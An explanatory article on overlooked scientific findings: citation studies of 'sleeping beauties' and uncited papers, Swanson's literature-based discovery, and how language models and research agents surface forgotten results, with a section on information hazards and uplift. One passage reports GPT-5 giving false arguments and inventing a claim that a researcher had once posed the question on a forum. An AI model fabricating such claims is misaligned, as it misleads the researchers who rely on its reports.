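# AI and the neglected scientific literature: benefits and risks of surfacing overlooked findings

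## What is a neglected finding, and how does an AI system surface one?

A neglected finding is a published result unknown to people who could use it. For example, Christian Pommerenke published the answer to a question about polynomials in 1961, but in 2025 an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős still listed the question, number 1043, as open. Sawhney and Sellke reported in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the language model GPT-5 found Pommerenke's answer.

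Scientists publish far more than anyone can read, and some of the unread work would be useful to someone. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can now search this literature, translate it and connect findings across papers for very little money. Mathematicians have used them to recover forgotten answers, and medical researchers are using them to look for overlooked treatments. The same tools might also help people find hazardous methods that few remember.

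The problem predates AI. In *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, a book on library policy, Wilson (1977) observed that a century-old discovery can still be part of the world's knowledge even if nobody alive has looked at the record of it.

### Unread papers, buried remarks and split results

In the simplest kind of neglect, the researchers who could use a paper never do. Gregor Mendel reported his pea-breeding experiments in 1865 and published them the next year, but biologists largely ignored them until several rediscovered them around 1900. Bawden (2004), in *Forgotten and Undiscovered Knowledge*, reviews the proposed explanations: Mendel was an amateur and a monk, his mathematics confused biologists, and readers did not see what pea hybrids had to do with inheritance. Bawden finds the last explanation the most interesting. It is also the hardest to address by building a better library,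 because a reader can have the paper in hand and still miss its relevance.

In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), the information scientist Don Swanson proposed two rough signs of neglect: hardly any citations for years after publication, and little other work on the same problem. A paper that was wrong or dull would also show both signs.

Other neglected findings appear in publications that are mainly about something else. Pommerenke dealt with problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems, and the reviewer who summarised the paper for MathSciNet, a standard index of mathematical publications, did not mention it. Titles, abstracts and subject headings describe a paper's main topic, so a remark like this does not appear in a catalogue. Citation counts don't help either, because the paper's readers may all be interested only in the theorems.

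Some results emerge only when someone reads two papers together. Suppose one group of medical papers shows that a substance A changes a bodily condition B, and another group shows that B affects a disease C. A link between A and C is then worth testing, even though no author has proposed it. This inference is called the ABC model, and forming new hypotheses by connecting published results in this way is called literature-based discovery. Swanson introduced the idea in 1986 as "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning published knowledge, often in separate pieces, that nobody has noticed or put together.

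*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) sets out two conditions for finding such knowledge in two groups of papers. The groups must be complementary, so that together they yield something useful that neither yields alone. They must also be "noninteractive", meaning that neither group cites the other and later authors seldom or never cite the two together. Where both conditions hold, it is possible that no one has considered the two literatures side by side. But a scientist may have made the connection without publishing it, so Swanson and Smalheiser confined their claims to the printed record.

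Swanson and Smalheiser blamed specialisation. Scientists cope with the growth of their literature by splitting into fields small enough to follow, and each split hides connections between the new fields. Among *n* papers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. MEDLINE, the medical database they searched, held 8 million records at the time, which makes about 32 trillion pairs. Nearly all of these pairs are worthless, but there are too many for any community of researchers to search for the useful ones.

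A missing link between a cause and a disease is only one of the things that can hide this way. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed five:

- a refutation or qualification of a hypothesis, published where the people who hold the hypothesis do not look
- a conclusion that nobody has drawn from premises already in print
- a set of weak, independent tests that add up to strong evidence
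- a solution to an analogous problem in another field
- a correlation between factors that nobody has noticed

The hidden refutation deserves more attention than it tends to get. Surfacing old work can take away a belief as well as supply one.

Undiscovered public knowledge and neglected findings overlap but are not identical. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues apply Swanson's term both to scattered pieces of knowledge and to whole articles that no one alive has read. Pommerenke, by contrast, knew what he had proved, but his comment was still a neglected finding because the people working on Erdős's problems did not know of it. A single topic can also involve every kind of neglect. Swanson's examples for magnesium as a migraine treatment include a German article with two citations in fifteen years, six sentences in a pharmacology book, and indirect links between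 separate literatures.

### Lost, secret and tacit knowledge

All these findings are in public texts that a person with the right question could read. That separates them from three other kinds of knowledge that are hard to access.

Lost knowledge has no surviving record, or none that anyone can locate. Neglected knowledge can easily become lost. Bawden recalls a comparison of information sources on chemical safety in which one important fact appeared only in an outdated printed reference book that had survived largely by luck. If the last copy had disappeared, the fact would have been lost, and better searching could not have recovered it. Secret knowledge has a record, but a company or a government keeps it private, so a search of the open literature does not find it.

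Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *What documents cannot do* (2021) concludes that if Polanyi was right, a scientific document is always an incomplete account of what its author knew. Samo Burja's essay *Intellectual Dark Matter* groups lost, proprietary and tacit knowledge as knowledge that the public cannot see, and argues that working institutions depend partly on such knowledge.

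Unlike the other two, tacit knowledge also affects the neglected findings themselves. A forgotten laboratory method may depend on a knack that its inventor thought too obvious to mention or could not describe, and anyone who surfaces the paper gets only what was written down. This matters little for a forgotten proof, because a competent mathematician can check it line by line.

### Four ways to surface a finding

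The easiest way to surface a neglected finding is to ask a language model and let it answer from what it learned in training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. What the model learns from the documents is spread across those numbers, with no index that leads back to a particular page, so the model can produce a result without its source.

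In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe rediscovering a published result with GPT-5's help. They asked the model how many checks an error-correcting code needs if it must avoid certain patterns drawn from networks of *n* points. After several false arguments and an invented claim that one of them had once asked the question on a web forum, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. They then found a construction that meets this bound and thought they had settled the question. Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was the same as his. When someone asked the stronger GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, it identified Alon's paper.

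The episode is an example of rediscovery, which means reaching, or presenting as new, a result that is already in print. It also shows how an AI system can surface a finding and hide its origin at the same time. Recall also cannot reach papers that appeared after training ended or were missing from the training text. It is probably weakest for the most neglected findings, since a model has little to learn from a result that appears once in an obscure journal. Asking a model for references is risky for the same reason. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, survey 34 peer-reviewed studies of literature searching. In one of these, researchers asked chatbots to reproduce the reference lists of published medical reviews. Adamidi and colleagues do not count this as retrieval, because the chatbots consulted no database.

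Retrieval means finding documents that bear on a question, and it gives the user something to check. Traditional search engines match words, which works if the searcher can guess the words the author used. Newer ones match meaning. A neural network converts each paper or passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and then ranks the documents by how close their lists are to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as vectors:

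cos θ = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

Here **q** stands for the question and **d** for the document. A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction, even if the texts share no words. This helps most where two fields have different names for the same thing. The answer to another Erdős problem, number 515, follows from a more general result in a 1984 paper, which used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question.

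An embedding represents a passage as a whole, which gives the method its reach, but Adamidi and colleagues note that it can miss the fine-grained concepts on which relevance depends. A one-line remark in a long paper is easily lost this way. One system in their survey, SemRank, addresses this by using a language model to identify the specific concepts in each document and in the question, and matching on those as well. Ranking rules can also put uncited papers at a disadvantage. RefAI, a medical search tool, weighs citations and journal impact alongside relevance. A search engine also can't find papers that are missing from its index.

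A research agent goes further. It is an AI system that searches, opens and reads documents over many steps and writes up what it found, and it can use what it reads at one step to decide on the next. LITERAS, another system in the survey, divides the job among four agents. One writes search strings for the medical database PubMed, another runs them and removes duplicates, a validator filters and ranks the articles, and a critic sends the search round again if too few pass. (The validator's criteria include recency, which is a poor one for anybody after a forgotten paper.)

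Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each Erdős problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. For number 1043, the 1961 comment led to an earlier paper by Pommerenke, in German, that contains most of the argument. GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs so that the two mathematicians could verify them. For number 750, it found a theorem on a slightly different question and used a short deduction to get a partial answer from it. An agent can therefore find passing remarks, papers in other languages and results that are one easy step from the question, which a searcher could not find from a ranked list of titles.

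An AI agent cannot show that a finding is absent from the literature, because it reads only what it can open. That leaves out much of the work that is behind paywalls or survives only on paper. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, and the mathematician Terence Tao have begun to post unsuccessful AI searches as a sign that a problem is open. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate". These searches can miss published answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems whose compilers used AI agents to audit the status of each entry, dropped a problem in group theory after a second review found that the answer was already in the literature.

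A graph of extracted facts is well suited to finding results that are split between papers. Software scans many papers and records each claim of the form "A affects B" as two points joined by an arrow. It then looks for pairs of points that are connected by a chain of arrows but not by a single arrow. In Influence Search, one of the systems that Smalheiser and colleagues describe, each arrow has a weight that depends on how often papers discuss the relation and how heavily their authors hedge it. Some newer systems add a language model that translates a plain question into a formal query of the graph.

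Graphs produce too many candidate links. If A has arrows to 100 conditions and each of those has arrows to 100 diseases, A alone yields up to 10,000. Errors also compound. Software that reads nine claims in ten correctly will get both steps of a two-step chain right only about 81 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Filtering the candidates is difficult because, as Smalheiser and colleagues point out, the hypotheses furthest from current knowledge are the most surprising and, other things being equal, the least likely to be true. A graph also holds only the kinds of relation that its designers chose to extract. Even a good chain still has to be tested, and Swanson and Smalheiser never claimed otherwise about theirs.

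### One search for every purpose

Most neglected findings are harmless, but some could cause harm. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, when that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type, the attention hazard, arises when someone merely draws attention to a potent idea or fact, even if it is already public. Surfacing a neglected finding draws attention to it, so it can create this type of hazard if the finding is dangerous.

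Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend. An AI system adds very little if it takes one minute to find a dangerous paper that anyone could find in ten, but it may add a lot if finding and understanding the paper would otherwise take a specialist with good German several months. Tacit knowledge limits uplift, because a search cannot retrieve a skill that nobody wrote down.

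Wilson argued in 1977 that people can have access to documents without having access to the knowledge in them. He thought people stay out of libraries mainly because using what is there takes time and effort. AI systems reduce that time and effort for everybody by doing the reading, the translating and much of the explaining. The steps that recovered Pommerenke's comment would work outside mathematics too. They would help a chemist who wants a safer solvent and also a person who wants to hurt someone, and both may type much the same question into the system. Until recently, the labour of searching gave some unintended protection against the misuse of hazardous old results.

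Two papers that are harmless on their own can also support a harmful conclusion when combined. An editor can weigh the danger of a single manuscript, but no editor has had the chance to review the combined conclusion.

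## How much published science is overlooked, and why?

No database records which findings are neglected, so information scientists count citations. By their counts, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 papers are heavily cited only after years with hardly any citations. Depending on the field, under a tenth to about a third of papers still have no citations after two decades. Neither figure measures neglect, because scientists often use work without citing it and sometimes cite work they have misunderstood.

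### Papers that became famous late

A sleeping beauty is a paper that scientists barely cite for years and then cite heavily. The name comes from Anthony van Raan, who studies citation data at Leiden University. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched about 20 million articles published since 1980, ignoring authors' citations of their own work. He set thresholds for three quantities:

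- length of sleep: 5 to 10 years from publication
- depth of sleep: at most one citation a year on average for a "deep" sleep, or between one and two for a "less deep" one
- awakening: at least 21 citations over the following four years

About a million articles appeared in 1988, and 48 of them had a deep sleep of ten years followed by an awakening. Raising the limit from one citation a year to two adds another 311. Van Raan summed up the pattern in a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, *N*:

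*N* ∝ *s*^(−2.7) × *c*ₛ^(2.5) × *c*ᵥᵥ^(−6.6)

Here *s* is the length of the sleep, *c*ₛ the number of citations during it, and *c*ᵥᵥ the number in the four years afterwards. Because of the last exponent, doubling the citations required after the sleep cuts the count by a factor of about 97. With looser thresholds, van Raan expected 100 to 1,000 cases a year, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of all papers. Later accounts sometimes give only the lower figure.

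Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003), in *Better late than never*, traced citations up to 2000 for almost 450,000 papers in the 1980 volume of the Science Citation Index. They counted a paper as delayed if it had only one citation in its first three years or, under a stricter rule, at most two in its first five. At first they also required at least 100 later citations, and 77 papers qualified under the three-year rule. But some of these came from journals whose papers averaged about 100 citations, so they changed the requirement to at least 50 citations and ten times the journal's average. With this change, 60 papers qualified under the three-year rule and 16 under the five-year rule.

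Glänzel then wrote up the result for a wider audience with Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), they put the rate at 1.3 per 10,000 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. They describe a quiet period of five years, but the 60 papers behind their rate came from the three-year rule. The five-year rule gives about 0.4 per 10,000. Their conclusion is also partly circular, because if citations are the test of significance, an important paper that nobody ever noticed isn't counted.

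### The beauty coefficient

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) gave each paper a score, the beauty coefficient, instead of using thresholds. They calculated it for 384,649 papers from the American Physical Society's journals and 22.4 million from the Web of Science, a database that covers the natural and social sciences. Both sets span more than a century.

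The score compares a paper's actual citations with a steady climb to its best year. Draw a straight line from the citations in the year of publication to the citations in the peak year. For each year up to the peak, take the height of the line, subtract that year's citations, and divide by that year's citations or by 1, whichever is larger. The beauty coefficient, *B*, is the sum of the results:

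*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), for every year *t* from 0 to the peak

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line and *c*ₜ the number of citations *t* years after publication.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the gaps are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0. The divisor is 1 in the first four years and the last gap is zero, so *B* is the sum of the gaps, 15. If the paper had received 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 citations, the gaps would be 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, the divisor in the first four years would be 2, and *B* would be 6. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line from the start scores 0.

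A single score cannot show separately how long a paper went uncited and how much it was cited afterward. A paper that goes 40 years without a citation and then gets 10 scores 195, the same as a paper that goes 4 years without one and then gets 130.

Ke and colleagues found scores from slightly below zero up to 11,600, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. The highest score belongs to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions, whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. To test whether chance could produce such scores, Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among the physics papers while respecting the order of publication. No paper scored above 30 after the shuffle, whereas one physics paper from 1951 had scored 1,722 with its real citations. A model in which highly cited papers attract still more citations also failed to reproduce the high scores.

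These results conflict less than their authors' language suggests. Van Raan had already described the distribution as continuous, so the number of cases above a cut-off depends on where it is set. Van Raan and Glänzel's team both set high cut-offs. Ke and colleagues, who set none, showed that delayed recognition comes in all degrees, but they could not derive a rate from that. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that identifying sleeping beauties by their coefficients still requires choosing a cut-off. The Works in Progress magazine article *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) credits Ke and colleagues with raising van Raan's estimate at least 100-fold, but a score without a cut-off cannot support that figure.

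The length of the follow-up also affects how many overlooked papers a study finds. All fifteen of the highest-scoring papers in the Web of Science went unrecognized for at least 46 years, so a study that follows papers for only 21 years cannot find any like them.

Whether an article counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the rule used. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) examined Garfield's 1980 article on the subject, which other authors cited only 10 times in 25 years. It fails the test that Garfield later set, which allows at most ten citations in the first decade, because the test includes self-citations and Garfield had cited the article 16 times himself. Mir and Ausloos count it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria because it received 20 citations between 2007 and 2010, although that is one short of van Raan's original minimum.

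Counts of sleeping beauties include only papers that somebody eventually noticed, so they miss those that are still overlooked. Ke and colleagues also left out the nearly 13 million Web of Science papers that had no citations at all. Late recognition seems to be rare. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan identified 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of becoming a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years. These low rates could mean that the other papers had little to offer, or that nobody looked at them.

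### Papers with no citations

Many academics believe that most papers are never cited. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar who develops software for citation analysis, traces the origins of this belief in *Myth busted* (2025). In 1990 the journalist David Hamilton reported in *Science* that 55 per cent of papers published between 1981 and 1985 had no citations five years later. David Pendlebury, the analyst who had supplied the data, soon objected that the count included editorials, obituaries and meeting abstracts, which scientists seldom cite. A higher figure, 90 per cent, comes from a 2007 magazine article by Lokman Meho. When the policy researcher Dahlia Remler asked him about it, Meho replied that the magazine's editor had written the sentence, probably after hearing the number at a lecture.

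The share of publications that go uncited varies widely by type of document. Nicolaisen and Frandsen (2019), in *Zero Impact*, counted 29.5 million documents published between 1996 and 2015 in seven subject areas of the Scopus database. About a quarter had no citations by December 2018. In engineering, the uncited share was 86 per cent for notes but 20 per cent for journal articles, and in physics it was 51 per cent for conference papers and 11 per cent for articles.

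The share of papers without citations also depends on their age. At BRACIS, a Brazilian conference on AI, 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 had no citations in May 2026, but *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) puts the uncited share at only about 12 per cent for papers at least three years old. Golosovsky (2020), in *Uncited papers are not unread*, followed papers from 1984 for 25 to 28 years, and the uncited share was still falling when he stopped.

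The table compares his results with two of the other large counts. Databases and definitions differ, so the columns do not show a trend.

| Field | 1980 papers, after 20 years (Glänzel and colleagues) | 1984 papers, after 25–28 years (Golosovsky) | 1996–2015 journal articles, in December 2018 (Nicolaisen and Frandsen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 7.1% | 11% |
| Biomedical research or medicine | 13% | – | 18% |
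| Mathematics | about 33% | 26% | 16% |
| Economics | – | 14% | – |
| Social sciences | – | – | 22% |
| Arts and humanities | – | – | 33% |

Narrower groups vary even more. Times Higher Education found that almost 77 per cent of 2012 publications in the visual and performing arts had no citations by 2017. Harzing found that 3.3 per cent of some 4,000 management articles from 2020 were uncited after about five years. In computer science, one estimate puts the uncited share for the whole discipline at 44.8 per cent after five years, but *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports 1.5 per cent for a large set of papers from computer systems conferences.

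Golosovsky argues that luck explains much of this. In his model, each paper has a certain appeal to authors, which sets how many "direct" citations it can expect. These come from authors who found the paper themselves, rather than in somebody else's reference list. If a paper can expect Λ direct citations and they arrive at random, its chance of receiving none is e^(−Λ). A respectable paper that can expect two therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. When appeal varies between papers in a simple (exponential) way, the uncited share of a whole field is

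*f* = 1 / (1 + *M*)

where *M* is the average number of direct citations per paper. If *M* is 3, a quarter of the papers have no citations. Golosovsky's data for physics, economics and mathematics all fell close to this curve.

He concludes that uncited papers are still read, but the model contains no data on reading. It supports only the weaker claim that luck and ordinary differences in appeal can explain why some papers go uncited, without assuming a separate class of worthless papers.

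### Use without citation, and citation without understanding

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points is sixth on Ke and colleagues' list, with a beauty coefficient of 3,978 and citations that took off in 2002. It described what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many variables in a few. By 2002, as Works in Progress notes, every basic statistics course taught the method, and researchers from psychology to palaeontology used it without citing Pearson. The citation counts therefore give the false impression that statisticians had ignored the paper for a century.

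Two more statistical methods have the same history. Ronald Fisher published his exact test in 1922, but citations to the paper rose sharply only in 2006. Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam described the Monte Carlo method in 1949, and citations to their paper rose sharply only in 2004. Both methods had been widely used for decades by then. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete is also among the top fifteen, although it led to a famous argument with Niels Bohr and a headline in the *New York Times*. A high beauty coefficient can therefore mean that a paper was forgotten, that citing habits changed, or that physicists could finally run experiments on a famous problem.

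Software gives a rough idea of how often work is used without being cited. Harzing counts more than 11,000 articles that mention her program Publish or Perish, but only slightly more than 2,000 list it in their references, even though she asks users to cite it.

Citations can also make a work look better known than it is. Remler wrote a blog post showing that the 90 per cent figure had no basis. Harzing checked the 15 publications in the Web of Science that cite the post and found that only four reported its conclusion correctly, while another four cited it in support of that figure.

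### Why useful papers go unread

Some papers appear before anyone can do much with them. In 1911 the pathologist Peyton Rous reported that an extract from a chicken's tumour, filtered to remove cells and bacteria, caused cancer in a healthy chicken. The cause was a virus, but Rous could not isolate it. According to Works in Progress, scientists recognised the importance of his work only after others isolated a leukaemia virus from mice in 1951. Rous won a Nobel Prize in 1966. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a method for preparing graphitic oxide, a compound that became valuable only later, because of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) gives an example from theory. The physicist Philip Wallace calculated the electronic properties of a single layer of graphite in 1947. His paper attracted little notice for 56 years,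 until experimenters learned to make such layers.

Scientists sometimes overlook a finding because they lack a theory that connects it to what they already accept. Mir and Ausloos recall that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave this explanation for biologists' slow acceptance of DNA as the hereditary material. Unusual work may face a milder version of the same problem. Jian Wang, who co-wrote a 2017 study of novelty and citation, told Pesquisa FAPESP that truly innovative papers began gathering their citations only about seven years after publication.

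Once a missing tool or theory arrives, better search can shorten the time before someone recalls the old paper it applies to. It would not have helped Rous in 1920, when nobody had the means to take his result further. At present, whether anyone recalls the paper soon can depend on luck. The most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 search was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

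Other papers are in the wrong field for the people who need them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest beauty coefficients in the Web of Science, about 80 per cent received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, a 1980 mathematical model of how proteins stick to surfaces appeared in a biology journal, but much of its later use was in physics. Readers in another field may not follow the journal or know the paper's terminology. Search by meaning can overcome both obstacles if the searcher already has a question that the paper answers, but sometimes nobody has that question yet. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published an anthropological study of conflict within a small group. Decades later, network scientists adopted its map of friendships as a standard test for software that detects communities, a use nobody could have searched for before the software existed.

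Even papers in prominent journals can be overlooked. *Like Sleeping Beauty, some research lies dormant for decades, study finds* (2015), Indiana University's press release on the work of Ke and colleagues, lists *PNAS*, *Nature* and *Science* as the journals that published the most sleeping beauties. Obscurity probably matters more than that list suggests, since the Web of Science long left out many journals from outside North America and Britain, and a paper missing from the database cannot be scored. Search almost completely removes this cause once a paper is online and indexed, but does not help before then.

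Language creates a similar barrier. In 1980 a German urology journal published K. M. Fabian's paper on a small spiral tube that is placed inside the prostate to keep the urinary passage open. The paper had two citations by 1989 and about a hundred more by 2004. Among Harzing's management articles, 115 that ran to five pages or more were uncited. Of these, 74 came from journals published outside the English-speaking countries, and two journals, one German and one Czech, accounted for 36.

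Part of this gap is a measurement error. The main databases cover few journals in languages other than English, so they miss the citations in those journals. Harzing compared a very small sample of research-active French, German and Brazilian scholars with colleagues in Melbourne, and found that the first group had respectable records in Google Scholar but were almost invisible in Scopus and the Web of Science. A paper in Portuguese may be well known to everyone in Brazil who needs it but neglected elsewhere. Cheap machine translation combined with search could help readers elsewhere more than almost any other group, because the finding is already complete and language is the only barrier.

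Crowding is harder to judge. It seems natural that more papers should mean more neglect, but each new paper also brings a list of references. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2008), in *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions*, studied 25 million papers and 600 million references from 1900 to 2006. They found that a simple expression predicts the share of papers that remain uncited after two years:

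share uncited = e^(−*βR*/*A*)

*A* is the number of papers published in a given year, *R* is the number of references available to cite them over the next two years, and *β*, about 0.015, is the fraction of those references that go at random to recent papers. A paper is less likely to be cited as *A* rises, because more papers compete for the references, and more likely as *R* rises. Papers published just before the world wars went uncited unusually often because so few papers followed them. Outside the humanities, the uncited share has generally fallen. From 1980 the main reason was that reference lists grew, almost doubling in length by 2004 in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine.

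So growth has not increased the share of papers that go uncited. It may still concentrate attention, since a single citation is enough for a paper to count as cited. Golosovsky's model includes authors who take references from the bibliographies of papers they have already chosen, a habit that can never benefit an uncited paper. Harzing credits online access with making reference lists longer and more comprehensive, but longer lists are not necessarily more varied if authors fill them from each other's bibliographies. A search engine can lead readers to papers outside those bibliographies, unless it ranks results by citation count.

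Much neglect is probably deserved. Some papers are wrong, some repeat what others have done better, and some answer questions that no longer matter. Others were useful, then forgotten for good reasons. Harzing mentions studies that only showed an experiment was not worth doing. Harzing also mentions the original report of a plant, the nodding club-moss, which went uncited while the plant itself was added to atlases and databases. A better search engine will return all of these alongside the undiscovered valuable papers, and someone who knows the subject still has to read the papers to tell them apart.

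## How did computers link unconnected papers before language models?

A search engine returns individual papers, so it helps little when an answer is spread over two papers that don't mention each other. Don Swanson published the first well-known example in 1986. It concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood stops flowing to the fingers or toes, typically in the cold.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

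One set of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome tend to have unusually viscous blood, and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, clump too readily. Another set reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, reduces both viscosity and clumping. Neither set cited the other, and Swanson found no paper that cited both. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which nobody had proposed in print.

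*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) explains that Swanson did this by hand, by comparing the titles of articles. Some later accounts credit Arrowsmith, a program he wrote with Neil Smalheiser, but they developed it only in the 1990s.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the results as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The patients were randomly assigned to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. The researchers measured blood flow in a finger at temperatures down to 10°C and timed how long the flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (*p* = 0.04; chance alone would produce a change at least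 this large about 4 times in 100). The reported comparison is with the same patients before treatment, not with the olive-oil group.

The comparison between the groups is weaker. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, against one of nine who took olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. Finger blood pressure in the coldest water was also 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil (*p* = 0.02). The trial found no benefit in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma, but at most 12 patients had that form. With so many temperatures, visits and subgroups to compare, a few *p*-values around 0.05 are not strong evidence.

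Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a preliminary report of the trial to support his general claim that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. The trial shows that the method can produce an idea worth testing, but whether fish oil works is a separate question, which few researchers pursued. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining and one was the 1989 trial. The fifth reported that fish oil had no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a syndrome whose many symptoms include Raynaud's.

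There is also some doubt about how much credit Swanson's method deserves. He had Raynaud's syndrome and often suffered from migraines, the subject of his next discovery. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay critical of the field, treats this as a sign that his procedure mostly gathered evidence for hunches he already had. That seems a little harsh, since a hunch about a disease does not identify a treatment. But Swanson had good reasons to look where he did, and a program starting from nothing would lack that guidance.

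### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, based on eleven indirect connections between the two. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine attacks. Another was that researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, which is associated with migraine.

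Eleven weak connections can make a fairly strong case if they are independent. If each has a one-in-five chance of reflecting something that happens in migraine, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent. The connections are not fully independent, though. Epilepsy and spreading depression both involve disturbed electrical activity in the brain, so if one of those links is irrelevant to migraine, the other is more likely to be irrelevant too.

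By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had counted more than 12 research groups that found a magnesium deficiency in people with migraine, or an improvement when patients took supplements. Fish oil never got nearly as much support. However, their count combines two different kinds of result and leaves out any groups that looked and found neither. The idea was also not entirely new, since the neglected works Swanson later collected include a German article on magnesium as a migraine treatment.

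Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven such cases from their first ten years. In one of them Swanson inferred that arginine taken by mouth might raise blood levels of a growth-related hormone, somatomedin C, and medical researchers proposed a clinical trial. Another case produced a warning. Clinical evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that it could make patients' thinking worse, and they brought this to the attention of neuroscientists. (Swanson also applied the method to viruses as potential weapons.)

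### Open and closed discovery

Researchers use the ABC model in two ways. In open discovery, they start with only A, the problem they want to solve. They look for every B that the literature connects with A, then for every C that it connects with one of those Bs, and discard any C that already appears with A in print. The remaining pairs of A and C are possible hypotheses. In closed discovery, they start with both A and C because they already suspect a connection, and look for Bs that might explain it. The letters can also be assigned the other way round, and Swanson and Smalheiser usually called the disease C and the possible treatment A.

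Arrowsmith could do both. For closed discovery it worked like this:

1. The user searched MEDLINE for titles about A and, separately, for titles about C.
2. The program listed every word that occurred in both sets of titles.
3. It removed the words on a stoplist, which in 1996 contained about 5,000 words too general to be informative.
4. It displayed the titles that shared each remaining word, so that the user could compare what the two literatures reported about it.
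5. The user read the promising articles and judged whether they added up to an argument.

If "viscosity" occurs in a title about fish oil and in another about Raynaud's, it passes to the fourth step. A word like "treatment" would occur in both sets for almost any pair of medical topics, so the stoplist that removed such words was very important. People compiled it by hand, and it had grown to nearly 9,500 words by 2006. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes two more filters. One kept or dropped words according to their relative frequency, and the other restricted candidates to a category such as dietary factors.

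Swanson and Smalheiser thought the last step, recognising a meaningful association, took a high level of expertise and could not be left to a program. They also saw the ambiguities of ordinary language as an obstacle to further automation. A shared word does not show that two papers agree. If one reported that a substance raises viscosity and the other that it lowers it, the program would still list "viscosity".

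Titles leave out most of what a paper reports, but more text adds more irrelevant words. Thilakaratne and colleagues cite one study in which titles alone worked better than abstracts, and another in which full text worked better than titles and abstracts.

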